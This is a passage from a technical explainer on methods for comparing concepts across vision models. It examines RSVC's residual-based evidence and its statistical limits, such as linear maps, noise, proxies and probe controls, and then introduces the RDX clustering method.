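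Both ball-game examples come from comparing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50. In the rugby category, ResNet-50 has a single concept that combines a player's arms and the ball. The map under-predicted this concept on patches showing limbs and a ball together, and over-predicted it on close-ups of the ball and on players' legs. Kondapaneni and colleagues infer that ResNet-18 represents legs separately from the ball and has no separate feature for arms. Part of the error may also come from the map being linear. A weighted sum can add evidence for a ball to evidence for a player, but it cannot require both, so a close-up of a ball is enough to raise the prediction.

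ResNet-50's volleyball concept responds to players in active positions, especially with their hands and arms near or above the net. The map under-predicted close-ups of volleyballs and players at the net, and over-predicted balls high in the air and close-ups of nets and other grids. Of the six ResNet-18 units that contributed most to the prediction, one responded to the edges of nets, balls high in the air and some grid-like textures that resemble nets. Another responded to athletes in indoor gyms, mostly to their lower bodies, and a third to close-ups of nets with hands or arms in view. The map approximated the ResNet-50 concept by combining these units, and several of its over-predictions match what the units respond to.

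This makes the volleyball explanation better supported than the others, for which the collages are the only evidence. Kondapaneni and colleagues gave the collages for all six concepts to ChatGPT-4o, and its descriptions mostly agreed with their own. But when asked whether two collages differed in meaning, it answered "yes" all six times, so these trials don't show whether it would ever answer "no".

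ChatGPT-4o also described the blue jay collage differently from the researchers. They called the over-predicted images random, but it described whole blue jays, close-ups of heads, and birds among branches and foliage. If the images are random, the MAE model may have nothing resembling the tail concept, but if they show other parts of the same bird, the model may have merged the tail with the rest of the jay. The residuals are the same in both cases, so only the description of the collage can be used to tell them apart.

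The six concepts are also not a random sample, because the researchers looked for important concepts with low similarity and chose examples that a person could interpret. A comparison on ImageNet yields 10,000 concepts from each model, so a few clear cases show that such differences exist but not how common they are. Kondapaneni and colleagues caution that a difference doesn't necessarily mean worse performance on the category, because there are many correct ways to recognise an object.

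### How common such concepts are

To look beyond single examples, the researchers plotted every concept's cross-model similarity against its importance for the reference model's decisions, for four pairs of models. In two pairs, the models differ in ImageNet accuracy: ResNet-18 (70.6%) with ResNet-50 (79.8%), and ViT-S (81.3%) with ViT-L (85.8%). In the other two, ResNet-50 with ViT-S and DINO with MAE, the accuracies are close or equal.

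Most concepts were shared to a considerable degree, with the densest parts of the plots above a similarity of 0.6. The ResNets had a longer tail of concepts with low similarity and low importance, which belong to one model but contribute little to its decisions. Every pair except DINO and MAE had several concepts with low or medium similarity and medium or high importance. The blue jay's tail comes from the DINO and MAE pair, so hands on a barbell are a stronger example of an unshared concept that matters to decisions.

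Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that differences between models come largely from concepts of medium similarity and medium importance, whose effects add up. Only a few concepts are both important and almost entirely unshared. If this is right, the six named cases are unusual, and most of the difference between two classifiers comes from many partial mismatches, each too slight to make a striking collage.

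The vision transformers' results need more careful interpretation than the ResNets'. In the ResNets, more important concepts tended to be easier to predict from the model's own activations, but some of the transformers had important concepts that were hard to predict even from their own activations. Same-model scores therefore matter especially for the strawberry and grey whale concepts, which both come from transformers.

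### Whether the errors change decisions

Kondapaneni and colleagues used the replacement test to check whether poor predictions affect the reference model's output. For each concept, they plotted the change in output against the drop in correlation from same-model to cross-model prediction.

As expected, the two sets of rebuilt activations were further apart when the drop was larger. A larger drop also went with a larger change in the category scores for important concepts, but for unimportant ones the scores hardly changed, however bad the prediction was. The winning category changed more often when a concept was both important and poorly predicted.

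These trends held roughly for all four pairs, although the plots for transformers had a different shape. The trends support using similarity and importance together to decide which concepts to inspect. They give less support to the claim that many middling concepts together account for most differences, because the test replaces one concept at a time and leaves the other nine in place. Testing that claim directly would require replacing several concepts at once.

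The DINO and MAE pair again differed from the other three. Its correlations dropped less, but its outputs changed by about as much. The same fall in similarity can thus affect one pair more than another, so it is risky to set a single threshold for "similar enough". Kondapaneni and colleagues could not tell whether the pretraining or the dataset was the cause, since only this pair classified birds. Bird species look alike, so a slight change in one concept might be enough to change which species the model predicts.

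### Changing the training

In another set of experiments, the researchers varied the training of a ResNet-18 and measured how much its concepts changed. The base model was a ResNet-18 trained on NABirds alone, with an accuracy of 34%. They compared it with four variants:

| Change to the training | Effect on concepts |
|---|---|
| A different random seed | Highly similar |
| 169 waterbird classes removed | Slightly more dissimilar concepts |
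| Photographs of cars added | Many more dissimilar concepts, in both directions |
| Early training on ImageNet, then NABirds | The most dissimilar concepts |

Two training runs that differed only in their random seed did not produce many dissimilar concepts, which makes it less likely that the differences between other models are accidents of the seed. The researchers also repeated the bird training of DINO and MAE with a second seed. Individual concepts changed, but the average similarity between the two models was again 0.80.

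#### The waterbirds

The waterbird experiment is less reassuring. The researchers trained a network without the 169 classes, froze everything except its final layer, and then trained that layer on all the birds. Accuracy fell from 34% to 25%, but the number of dissimilar concepts rose only slightly, which surprised the researchers.

The lost accuracy probably reflects a real difference in the representations. The final layer reads the same activations that RSVC compares, and it was retrained on every species. If those activations had held as much usable information about species as the base model's, accuracy should have been closer to 34%. Training the final layer separately could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

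RSVC probably registered so little partly because it fits each map within a single category. To score well, a map must distinguish a duck's head from its wing or from the water around it, and a network can learn those distinctions from other birds. Classification accuracy depends on telling one species from another, and the details that separate two similar gulls may not be among the ten concepts for either. The small losses may also be spread over many concepts, with few of them falling into the range that counts as dissimilar. That would fit the earlier finding about concepts of medium similarity.

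High similarity on most concepts does not guarantee that two models perform equally well. RSVC was sensitive to a pink square that only one network used, but much less sensitive to the absence of 169 kinds of bird from the training data.

#### The cars

Adding cars raised the number of dissimilar concepts far more than the waterbird experiment did. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on NABirds and Stanford Cars, a collection of car photographs labelled by model, and it reached 37% on the combined task. When they instead froze the base model and retrained its final layer on both collections, it reached 26%. This gap of 11 percentage points is close to the 9 points in the waterbird experiment, so the number of dissimilar concepts is a poor measure of how much worse one model performs. The number seems to depend more on whether the training introduced an unfamiliar kind of image.

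Some of the new concepts make sense. One in the car-trained network responds to the racing stripe of a Shelby Mustang, but the map from the base model sometimes predicted it for blue cars of any model. Another seems to capture features common to Mercedes cars, though the researchers found it harder to say what the base model's activations lacked. In the other direction, two of the base model's concepts respond to cars of a particular colour, one to orange and the other to yellow. The map from the car-trained network over-predicted these concepts for other shades of the same colours. This is what one would expect if a network trained only on birds sorts cars by colour, while one trained on cars also distinguishes the models.

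The dissimilarity also grew in the other direction, which is harder to explain. The car-trained network's training data included all the same bird images, but its activations predicted some of the base model's bird concepts poorly. Most of those concepts were hard to interpret, and the clearest example was loosely related to sandy textures. Perhaps training on cars left less room in the network for details useful only for birds, but the experiment doesn't test this.

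To choose these examples, the researchers kept concepts in the top quarter for their effect on the category scores, looked at the 15 with the largest drops in similarity, and selected by hand the ones that were easiest to interpret. This turned up no car concepts from the base model, so they searched again among the concepts with the largest effect on the scores and found the orange and yellow cars. The researchers therefore present examples they could explain, and they say that the explanation of the models' behaviour is incomplete.

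### Earlier layers

All these results concern the layer just before the output. For the other layers, Kondapaneni and colleagues used the quicker method of matching each concept with its closest counterpart in the other model. They averaged the best matches over concepts and categories for each pair of selected layers.

In all four pairs, similarity was highest in the early layers and declined with depth, then rose slightly towards the end. The early similarity is unsurprising, because the early layers of most image classifiers respond to simple features such as edges and colours. The rise at the end may occur because both models must sort images into the same categories.

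The most similar layers were sometimes at different depths in the two models. The first 26 layers on the researchers' list for ResNet-50 were most similar to the first four blocks of ViT-S, which agrees with earlier findings that transformers reach a comparable stage in fewer layers. For the two transformers of different sizes, a broad band of middle layers in one matched a broad band of middle layers in the other. The first three blocks of DINO resembled the first eight of MAE, but the similarity dropped sharply after that.

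The matching scores are probably too low. On the final layers, where the researchers computed both measures, regression gave a higher similarity than matching for most concepts. The two measures were correlated, so the matching scores can still show which layers are most alike.

### Later work

The closest later studies mostly propose alternatives to RSVC rather than repeat its experiments. In presenting one alternative, Kondapaneni and colleagues criticise RSVC, their own earlier method, for extracting concepts from each model separately, so that the two models' concepts partly overlap and can be hard to compare. They add that RSVC wasn't designed to look for differences and finds them only as a by-product of measuring similarity.

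Sparse autoencoders and two simpler techniques had the same weakness that NMF showed on the handwritten digits. They often failed to reveal differences that the researchers had built into the models. The comparison did not include RSVC's collages of over- and under-predictions, so the experiments don't settle how well the residuals themselves work.

*Aligning and Comparing Vision Representations to Improve Understanding and Performance* (Kondapaneni, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes RSVC, describes an early hope for a method that could explain precisely why two models disagreed on a particular prediction. Kondapaneni came to think that many explanation methods are not designed for a specific use and simplify models too much, partly because users prefer simple explanations. The thesis also notes that large models and datasets can produce thousands of explanations, far more than a person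 can read. RSVC's similarity and importance scores help filter them, but the researchers still had to choose the interpretable examples by hand.

*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2025) also breaks down the similarity of vision transformers into individual concepts, and finds some that are universal across models. It defines a concept as a curved surface in the space of activations, not as a single direction. In a workshop version of the work, Vielhaben and colleagues report that this definition did better than linear ones in a sanity check. If important concepts are often curved, some of RSVC's low scores may come from describing them linearly.

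A study with human participants is relevant to whether concept scores agree with what people see in the images. Dhimoila and colleagues showed people the images that most strongly activated a feature in one model, then asked which of two other sets of images belonged to its counterpart in a second model. The features came from sparse autoencoders, and the researchers had already used their own benchmark to score how well the counterparts matched. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for features with high alignment scores as for those with low scores, and 2.75 times as high as for features from autoencoders trained without alignment. The benchmark differs from RSVC's correlation, so this is indirect support at best. An equivalent test for RSVC would ask people to tell under-predicted patches from over-predicted ones without knowing which model had produced the concept.

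## What a large residual does and does not prove

Kondapaneni and colleagues read the barbell residuals as a sign that ViT-S has no feature for hands lifting weights. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. ResNet-50's coefficients measure a real pattern, so there is something to predict.
2. The fitted map is close to the best linear map from ViT-S's activations to those coefficients.
3. If the activations contained the information, the best linear map would recover it.
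4. If ViT-S represented the concept anywhere, these activations would contain the information.

If all four premises hold, a failed prediction means that ViT-S lacks the concept. This could mean that ViT-S has nothing of the kind or that it merges hands on a bar with something else. If a premise fails, the large residual may instead come from noise or reconstruction error in the coefficients, from too little data or too strong a penalty, or from information in a form or place that the map cannot read.

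### Noise in the target

The same-model baseline shows noise from the factorisation but not noise from training. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, describe a representation as a signal that models share plus each model's own bias and noise. They expected more noise for things that are rare in the training data, and tested this on common English words, whose frequencies are easy to measure. Language models and text-embedding models agreed better about a word's nearest neighbours when the word was more frequent. The results suggest that noise is inversely proportional to the square root of frequency, so a word a quarter as common would have about twice the noise.

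If the same is true of images, ResNet-50's response to an unusual image is partly accidental. Its own activations contain the accidental part, so the same-model score stays high, but another network's activations cannot predict it. The residuals would then look the same as those for a concept that ViT-S lacks.

Retraining the reference model from several random seeds can separate the two cases, because an accident of one training run should not recur in the others. Individual concepts changed when Kondapaneni and colleagues retrained DINO and MAE with a second seed, so a claim about average similarity is safer than a claim about a single concept, such as the blue jay's tail.

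Attributing a difference to the architecture also requires several training runs. The ViT-S in the barbell comparison was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset than the one ResNet-50 was trained on. If ViT-S really has no feature for hands on a bar, the reason could be its design, its training data or chance.

Two models can also share an attribute but give it different strengths, which Bangachev and colleagues count as bias. Both networks might detect hands on a bar but rank the photographs differently by the strength of that attribute. A simple check is to predict whether each coefficient is zero or above zero, rather than its exact value. If the prediction becomes much better, the models differ in how strongly they represent the attribute, not in whether they have it.

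### Too little data or too strong a penalty

The 80 patches of the smallest categories come from five photographs, 16 from each. Patches from the same photograph share its lighting, people and gym, so the 80 are not independent examples. The fitted map may be far from the best linear map simply because the fit used only five scenes.

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) is an extreme case of scarce data. It fits linear maps between five language models, and some of the maps have more than four million weights estimated from 128 examples. When a held-out text's activations were mapped into another model, the nearest of 32 candidates was still the right text 70% to 97% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. But this test requires only that the mapped activations be closer to the right text's activations than to those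 of the other 31. A map can pass it with large errors on every unit, and those errors would be the residuals.

The same-model baseline removes only part of this problem. ResNet-50 and ViT-S have different numbers of units in the layers that RSVC compares, so the two regressions estimate different numbers of weights. A more direct check is to refit the map on half the patches. If the residuals are noticeably larger than with the full set, adding more patches would probably shrink them further. Refitting with a weaker penalty tests whether the penalty is also making the residuals larger.

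The number of concepts extracted also affects the result, and more data doesn't remove this effect. Kondapaneni and colleagues tried between 5 and 20 concepts per category, and the number of dissimilar concepts grew faster than the total. One likely reason is that the extra concepts are finer and explain less of the activations, so noise makes up more of them. A count of "concepts that the other model lacks" therefore depends partly on how many concepts the researcher asked for. Two counts are comparable only if the settings are the same, and a named concept is more convincing if it still appears when the settings change.

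### Information that a linear map cannot read

The third premise can fail completely. Let $a$ and $b$ be two independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the reference model's concept $u$ be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This is the exclusive-or of $a$ and $b$. Suppose that the predicting model has one unit for $a$ and another for $b$, both without noise. Everything needed to compute $u$ is there, since

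$$u = a + b - 2ab$$

holds exactly in all four cases. But $u$ is 1 half the time whether $a$ is 0 or 1, so $a$ has zero covariance with $u$, and so does $b$. The best linear map gives both units a weight of zero and predicts the average every time.

| $a$ | $b$ | $u$ | Best linear prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | +½ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | +½ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | −½ |

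The $R^2$ is 0. If the regression had the product $ab$ as a third input, it would be 1.

Now suppose the predicting model's units are coin flips unrelated to the pictures. The best linear prediction is again ½ every time, and every residual is the same as before, so no way of sorting or displaying the residuals can distinguish the two cases.

Exclusive-or is an unlikely visual concept, but many visual concepts require two features at once. If $u$ is 1 only when $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the best linear prediction is $a/2 + b/2 - 1/4$, and the $R^2$ is 2/3. This prediction is too high for inputs with only one of the two features, which fits the over-predicted close-ups of the ball in the rugby case. The same errors could occur even if ResNet-18 had perfect features for arms and for balls, so the collages are weak evidence that it has no feature for arms.

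Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the dependence on the map precise. They start from a set of permitted predictors, $\mathcal{V}$, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible values of a target $Y$. A predictor's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. Write $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ for the lowest average loss that any permitted predictor achieves when it has $X$ as input, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ for the lowest without any input. The usable information from $X$ to $Y$ is the improvement:

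$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information when every possible predictor is permitted. When only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a certain fixed variance are permitted, it equals $R^2$ times the variance of the target. In the exclusive-or example, usable information is 0 for linear predictors and rises to ¼, the whole variance of $u$, when they can also use the product.

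Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with encryption. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original text, but a reader who cannot decrypt it can use almost none of it. Decryption adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it makes much more of it usable. A network's later layers can similarly make information readable by a linear map when it wasn't before. Almudévar and Ortega apply the theory to comparisons between networks and conclude that similarity depends on which maps are permitted. Two representations can differ under a rigid family of maps and be equivalent under a flexible one. The claim "ViT-S lacks the concept" should therefore include a qualifier such as "in linearly readable form".

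The qualifier matters little in the layer just before the output. Only the final layer follows, and it computes each category's score as a weighted sum of the activations. If no weighted sum of those activations recovers hands on a bar, the final layer can't isolate them either. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar rationale in neuroscience, where researchers take linear decodability as a rough guide to what a later stage of the system can easily read. The rationale is weaker for earlier layers, because the layers after them are nonlinear and may compute the missing product.

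### Richer maps and control tasks

Replacing the linear map with a small neural network would allow it to learn products, but a flexible enough map can compute the concept itself. If ViT-S's activations preserve most of the image, the network could learn to detect hands on a bar, and its success would then reflect its own abilities more than ViT-S's.

Researchers studying language models ran into this problem with probes, small models that predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a network's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each English word a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. They subtracted accuracy on the random tags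 from accuracy on the real tags and called the difference selectivity.

| Probe on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained only 0.1 percentage points on the real task but more than 20 on the meaningless one, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units recovered much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably help.

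Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a different kind of probe, which reached 74.48% on random tags. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the control's assumption that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. Activations that clearly preserve each word's identity make any tags attached to words easier to learn, even for a simple probe.

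RSVC already tests on held-out photographs, which guards against memorisation but not against a map that computes the concept itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows how serious this problem can be in causal abstraction, a method that tests whether a network carries out an algorithm by matching the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activations. If the matching can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm fits any network perfectly under mild conditions. In experiments, the fit was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights, and the learned maps also worked on unseen test data.

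This suggests fitting the same nonlinear map to an untrained copy of ViT-S as a control for residual analysis. Only the improvement from using the trained network's activations instead of the untrained copy's is evidence that ViT-S learned anything about hands.

A second control comes from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a language model's written reasoning into another run leads to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance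 and 1 is perfect.

The same test would work for barbells. It involves shuffling the hands coefficients among the patches that show plates, and separately among the patches that don't, then refitting the map. If the map relies only on plates, it will predict the shuffled coefficients about as well as the real ones. Better predictions on the real ones mean that ViT-S's activations contain some information about hands, even if the residuals are still large.

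### How much a linear map misses in practice

Recent measurements suggest that nonlinear maps usually add little. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) compared a linear map with a kernel map, a flexible form of nonlinear regression, for 136 pairs of models processing the same prompts. The kernel map raised $R^2$ by only about 0.05. *DuoJEPA* (2026) found that even an unrestricted linear map did at most marginally better than a rotation at translating between the representations of two separately trained models.

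Results for single properties are consistent with this. *Refit the Probe* (2026) examines small sequence models on tasks such as matching brackets. In models where a linear probe scored 0.560 and 0.572 in two layers, a probe with a hidden layer scored no higher, at 0.525 and 0.517. The information seems to have been missing, not just hidden from linear probes.

There are exceptions, and no theorem rules them out in general. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and store them in a nonlinear "onion" arrangement. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) proves that two models can share many analogies, such as king is to queen as man is to woman, without any linear map between their representations. A linear map is guaranteed under the stricter condition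 that each pair of inputs is as similar in one model as in the other.

The average gain of 0.05 is also weak reassurance for RSVC, because an average over a whole representation can hide a few concepts that a nonlinear map would predict much better. RSVC selects for exactly those concepts, since it picks the worst predicted of thousands. Even if linear maps are adequate for 99% of concepts, the remaining 1% could make up a large share of the collages that a person inspects. Running a nonlinear map with controls on every concept takes too much compute, but running it on the six that go into a paper takes little.

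### Looking in the wrong place

RSVC uses only the class token from ViT-S's final layer. A feature for hands could exist in the activations for individual tiles, or halfway through the network, but be missing from that token because it contributes little to predicting the category. A large residual would then correctly indicate that the token lacks the feature, even though the model computes it elsewhere.

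Layer depth matters even between similar models. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) maps a small language model's activations to a larger one's and pairs layers at about the same relative depth, because layers at different depths tend to behave differently. It also proposes using all the small model's layers together to predict one layer of the large model instead. For the barbell concept, this would mean giving the regression every layer of ViT-S, tiles included. The regression would then have many more weights, so it would need many more patches than a single ImageNet category provides.

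If that map also failed, it would be fair to say that ViT-S has no linearly readable feature for hands on a bar. A failure on the class token alone supports only the narrower claim that the part of ViT-S that determines its answer has no such feature.

### Absent or merged

ViT-S seemed to treat calm whales and breaching whales alike, which differs from having no feature for whales. A small calculation shows what merging does to residuals. Let $u$ be 1 for a calm whale and $v$ be 1 for a breaching one, and suppose that the two are equally common and independent. The predicting model has only their sum, $u + v$. The best linear map puts a weight of ½ on the sum, the $R^2$ is ½, and the residual is

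$$e = \frac{u - v}{2}$$

The map under-predicts patches with only a calm whale and over-predicts patches with only a breaching one. Merging therefore typically produces over-predictions with a clear theme.

Over-predictions that share a theme can mean that the model merges two things, but they are also typical of a proxy, such as plates in the six-patch example. A new collection of patches, in which plates are equally common with and without hands, can separate the two explanations. On these patches, a map that can use only plates gives them a weight of zero, so the over-predictions lose their theme if plates were a proxy. If the model merges two things, the theme remains because the activations respond to both.

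### Why "overweights plates" describes the map

Because of the proxy, it is wrong to say that ViT-S overweights plates. In the six-patch example, the fitted map gives plates a weight of 1/3. The weight would be 1 without patches 3 and 4, and 0 if both were duplicated. These differences come only from the photographs, since the predicting model is the same in all three cases.

The weight is fitted to predict ResNet-50's coefficient from ViT-S's activations on these particular patches. ViT-S's own task is to choose among a thousand categories, and it may rely on plates heavily, slightly or not at all. To find out, a researcher would have to change the plates in a photograph and measure how ViT-S's own barbell score changes.

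The same caution applies to under-predictions. Calling ViT-S "insensitive to hands" suggests that its output would stay the same if the hands disappeared, which the regression did not test.

### Why under-predicted patches show the concept

A short calculation shows how strongly the residuals favour patches that express the concept. Least squares with a constant term leaves the residual $e$ uncorrelated with the prediction $\hat{y}$. Since the true value is $y = \hat{y} + e$, the covariance of the residual with the true value is

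$$\mathrm{Cov}(e, y) = \mathrm{Cov}(e, \hat{y}) + \mathrm{Var}(e) = \mathrm{Var}(e)$$

By definition, $\mathrm{Var}(e)$ is $(1 - R^2)$ times $\mathrm{Var}(y)$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$\mathrm{Corr}(e, y) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}} = \sqrt{1 - R^2}$$

In the six-patch example, $R^2$ is 1/9, so the correlation is about 0.94. Adding the lasso penalty of 0.1 raises it to 0.96. Even with a cross-model similarity of 0.8, where $R^2$ is about 0.64, the correlation is about 0.6. The formula is only approximate on held-out patches, but the tendency is the same.

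Sorting patches by residual is largely sorting them by the concept. When a concept is hard to predict, the under-predicted patches tend to show it, whether the cause is its absence from the other model, nonlinearity, noise or too little data. A collage full of hands is therefore little evidence of why the prediction failed. RSVC leaves out the ten strongest patches, but the next strongest take their place.

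In the pink-square experiment, for example, the similarity was about zero, so the under-predicted patches had to be mostly those with the square and the over-predicted ones mostly those without it. The collages matched this, so they added little information beyond the score.

A better comparison matches each strongly under-predicted patch with a well-predicted patch that has nearly the same true coefficient, and displays the two sets side by side. Among patches with equal coefficients, a larger residual can only come from a lower prediction, so any visible difference between the sets relates to what the map responds to. In the six-patch example, the three patches with hands all have a coefficient of 1, and the worst predicted is patch 3, the only one of the three without plates. Among the three patches without hands, the worst predicted is patch 4, the only one with plates. Both comparisons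 identify plates as the proxy, whereas the ordinary collage of under-predictions would have shown hands.

Over-predictions are easier to match because non-negative factorisation sets many coefficients to exactly zero. If the matched sets look alike, the map has no visible proxy. This result is equally consistent with absence, noise and the exclusive-or case.

### Translating and matching

Low similarity can also come from testing for the wrong kind of correspondence. Dhimoila and colleagues' two standards, translation between representations and one-to-one consistency of concepts, would be equivalent if different lists of coefficients always rebuilt different activations. Sparse autoencoders don't meet this condition. Those in the study had eight times as many features as the activations had dimensions, so several lists can rebuild the same activations. Requiring most coefficients to be zero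 didn't restore the equivalence in practice.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on three vision models with different goals and scored the results for both properties, with higher scores being better.

| Goals of training | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Reconstruction and translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Reconstruction and consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
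| All three | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Universal sparse autoencoders, an earlier method, show how translation can succeed without consistency. Each model has its own encoder, and the features from any encoder must rebuild the activations of every model. Suppose that both encoders discover wheels early in training, one in slot 12 of its list and the other in slot 40. The decoders can simply learn to produce wheels from either slot. Translation then works, but the two lists never agree about which slot means wheels, and training has no strong reason to correct this. Dhimoila and colleagues add a penalty for disagreement between the lists and call the result a coupled sparse autoencoder. It scores 0.80 on consistency, compared with 0.44 for the universal version, and the two are practically equal on translation. (Crosscoders, which make both models share one list by design, have artefacts of their own.)

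An experiment with artificial data shows that a comparison can make shared concepts look missing. It used two data sets with 32 underlying factors each, 8 shared and 24 private. Autoencoders trained only for reconstruction recovered all the private factors but put only 2.5% of the shared factors in the same slot of both lists, so a slot-by-slot comparison would have suggested that the data sets had almost nothing in common. Training for translation raised that figure to 97.5% and still recovered 98.8% of the private factors, but reconstruction got worse.

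RSVC's regression can predict a concept even if the predicting model has no single concept that matches it. A large residual is therefore stronger evidence of a difference than a failure to match concepts between the two models' lists. This also means that a small residual doesn't show that the predicting model has the concept as a separate unit.

The human study by Dhimoila and colleagues also gives reason to be cautious about collages. Its eight volunteers made 2,063 choices in which guessing would be right 50% of the time. They picked the right counterpart 51.7% of the time for features from autoencoders trained without alignment, 58.6% for badly aligned features and 66.5% for well-aligned ones. Difficulty also varied far more between features than between people, so a few hand-picked collages are a poor guide to the rest.

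### Intervening on the models

Every check so far concerns what a map can read from ViT-S's activations. That information may not affect ViT-S's behaviour. Testing whether it does requires changing something in ViT-S, and the replacement test intervenes only on ResNet-50.

The simplest test is to paint the hands out of the photographs, leaving the bar and the plates, and compare ViT-S's activations before and after. If the activations change consistently, and in a different way than when an equal area of floor is painted out, then they carry information about hands after all. If the barbell score also changes, then ViT-S uses that information.

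Model stitching tests all the concepts together, so unlike the replacement test, it shows the combined effect of many small errors. A researcher runs a picture through the predicting model, converts the activations with a fitted map, and feeds them to the reference model's final layer. Almudévar and Ortega divide the stitched accuracy by the reference model's normal accuracy, do this in both directions, and take the lower score as the similarity. They prove that any extra loss from stitching measures the usable information about the label that the reference model has and the predicting model cannot supply.

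Researchers can also intervene on activations by removing the direction along which a probe reads a concept and checking whether the behaviour changes. An unchanged output doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept, because the model may carry the same information along several directions (*Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test*). Fitting a new probe after the removal shows whether the information is gone. Tests based on interventions can still mislead if they allow an unlimited map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, such a test produced near-perfect matches with untrained networks.

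## Finding differences without predicting one model from the other

Many of the doubts about residuals concern the fitted map, which may be too simple, too heavily penalised or fitted on too little data. Other methods avoid fitting a map and instead find groups of inputs that lie close together in one model's representation but not in the other's.

To redo the six-patch example this way, suppose that one model's only feature is hands and the other's is plates. In the hands model, patches 1, 2 and 3 coincide, as do patches 4, 5 and 6. In the plates model, patches 1, 2 and 4 coincide, as do patches 3, 5 and 6. Four pairs coincide in the hands model but not in the plates model: 1 and 3, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 4 and 6. Each pair includes patch 3 or patch 4, the patches with the largest residuals.

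### Comparing neighbours instead of activations

The units of two models don't correspond, so it is better to compare the distances between inputs' representations than the activations. Rotating a representation, for example, changes the activations but not the distances. *Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) therefore lists how similar an input is to every other input in each model, then compares the two lists.

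They tried this on pairs of ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Most of the 10,000 test images had high scores, but about 710 scored below 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. The two networks disagreed most about the categories of these images and misclassified most of them. A method that lists differences therefore needs a baseline comparison of two such runs.

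### How RDX works

Kondapaneni and colleagues proposed Representational Difference Explanations (RDX) after RSVC. RDX produces grids of images that one model places close together and the other does not. It looks for groups of images specific to model A as follows, and a second run with the models swapped finds those specific to model B.

Raw distances in two models can be on different scales, so for each image $i$, RDX ranks all the other images by their distance from $i$, separately in each model. If image $j$ is the third closest to $i$ in model A, the rank distance $D^A_{ij}$ is 3.

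**Difference function.** Subtracting the ranks would treat all changes of the same size alike. Suppose that one pair of images has a rank distance of 500 in A and 600 in B, and another pair has 1 in A and 101 in B. Both differences are −100, but the first pair is far apart in both models, whereas the second goes from nearest neighbours to distant ones. RDX divides by the smaller of the two ranks, which gives −0.2 for the first pair and −100 for the second. The full formula is

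$$G_{ij} = \tanh\!\left(\gamma \, \frac{D^A_{ij} - D^B_{ij}}{\min(D^A_{ij},\, D^B_{ij})}\right)$$

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so a few extreme ratios can't dominate. The constant $\gamma$ sets how soon it levels off. When $\gamma$ is 0.1, one of the values the researchers used, the first pair gets −0.02 and the second gets almost exactly −1.

**Affinity matrix.** RDX next turns each difference into a positive number, the affinity:

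$$F_{ij} = \exp(-\beta\, G_{ij})$$

With $\beta = 5$, the first pair has an affinity of 1.1 and the second has an affinity of 148. A pair with equal ranks in both models has an affinity of 1, and a pair much closer in B than in A has an affinity near zero. Image $j$ may be the nearest neighbour of $i$ even if $i$ is not the nearest neighbour of $j$, so RDX averages $F_{ij}$ and $F_{ji}$.

**Spectral clustering.** The images form a network whose link strengths are the affinities. Spectral clustering divides this network into groups of reasonably balanced size while keeping the total strength of the links between groups as low as possible. To get $m$ groups, RDX computes $m+1$ and discards the one with the lowest average affinity, which mostly contains images that both models arrange in the same way.

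A cluster can contain hundreds of images. RDX finds the image with the strongest links to its nearest neighbours in the cluster and displays it with those neighbours in a three-by-three grid. The digit comparisons below used three grids for each model, and the others used five.

An RSVC collage shows only a sample of the images that express a concept, whereas an RDX concept is the grid itself, so a viewer sees all of it.

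### Why not compare concepts?

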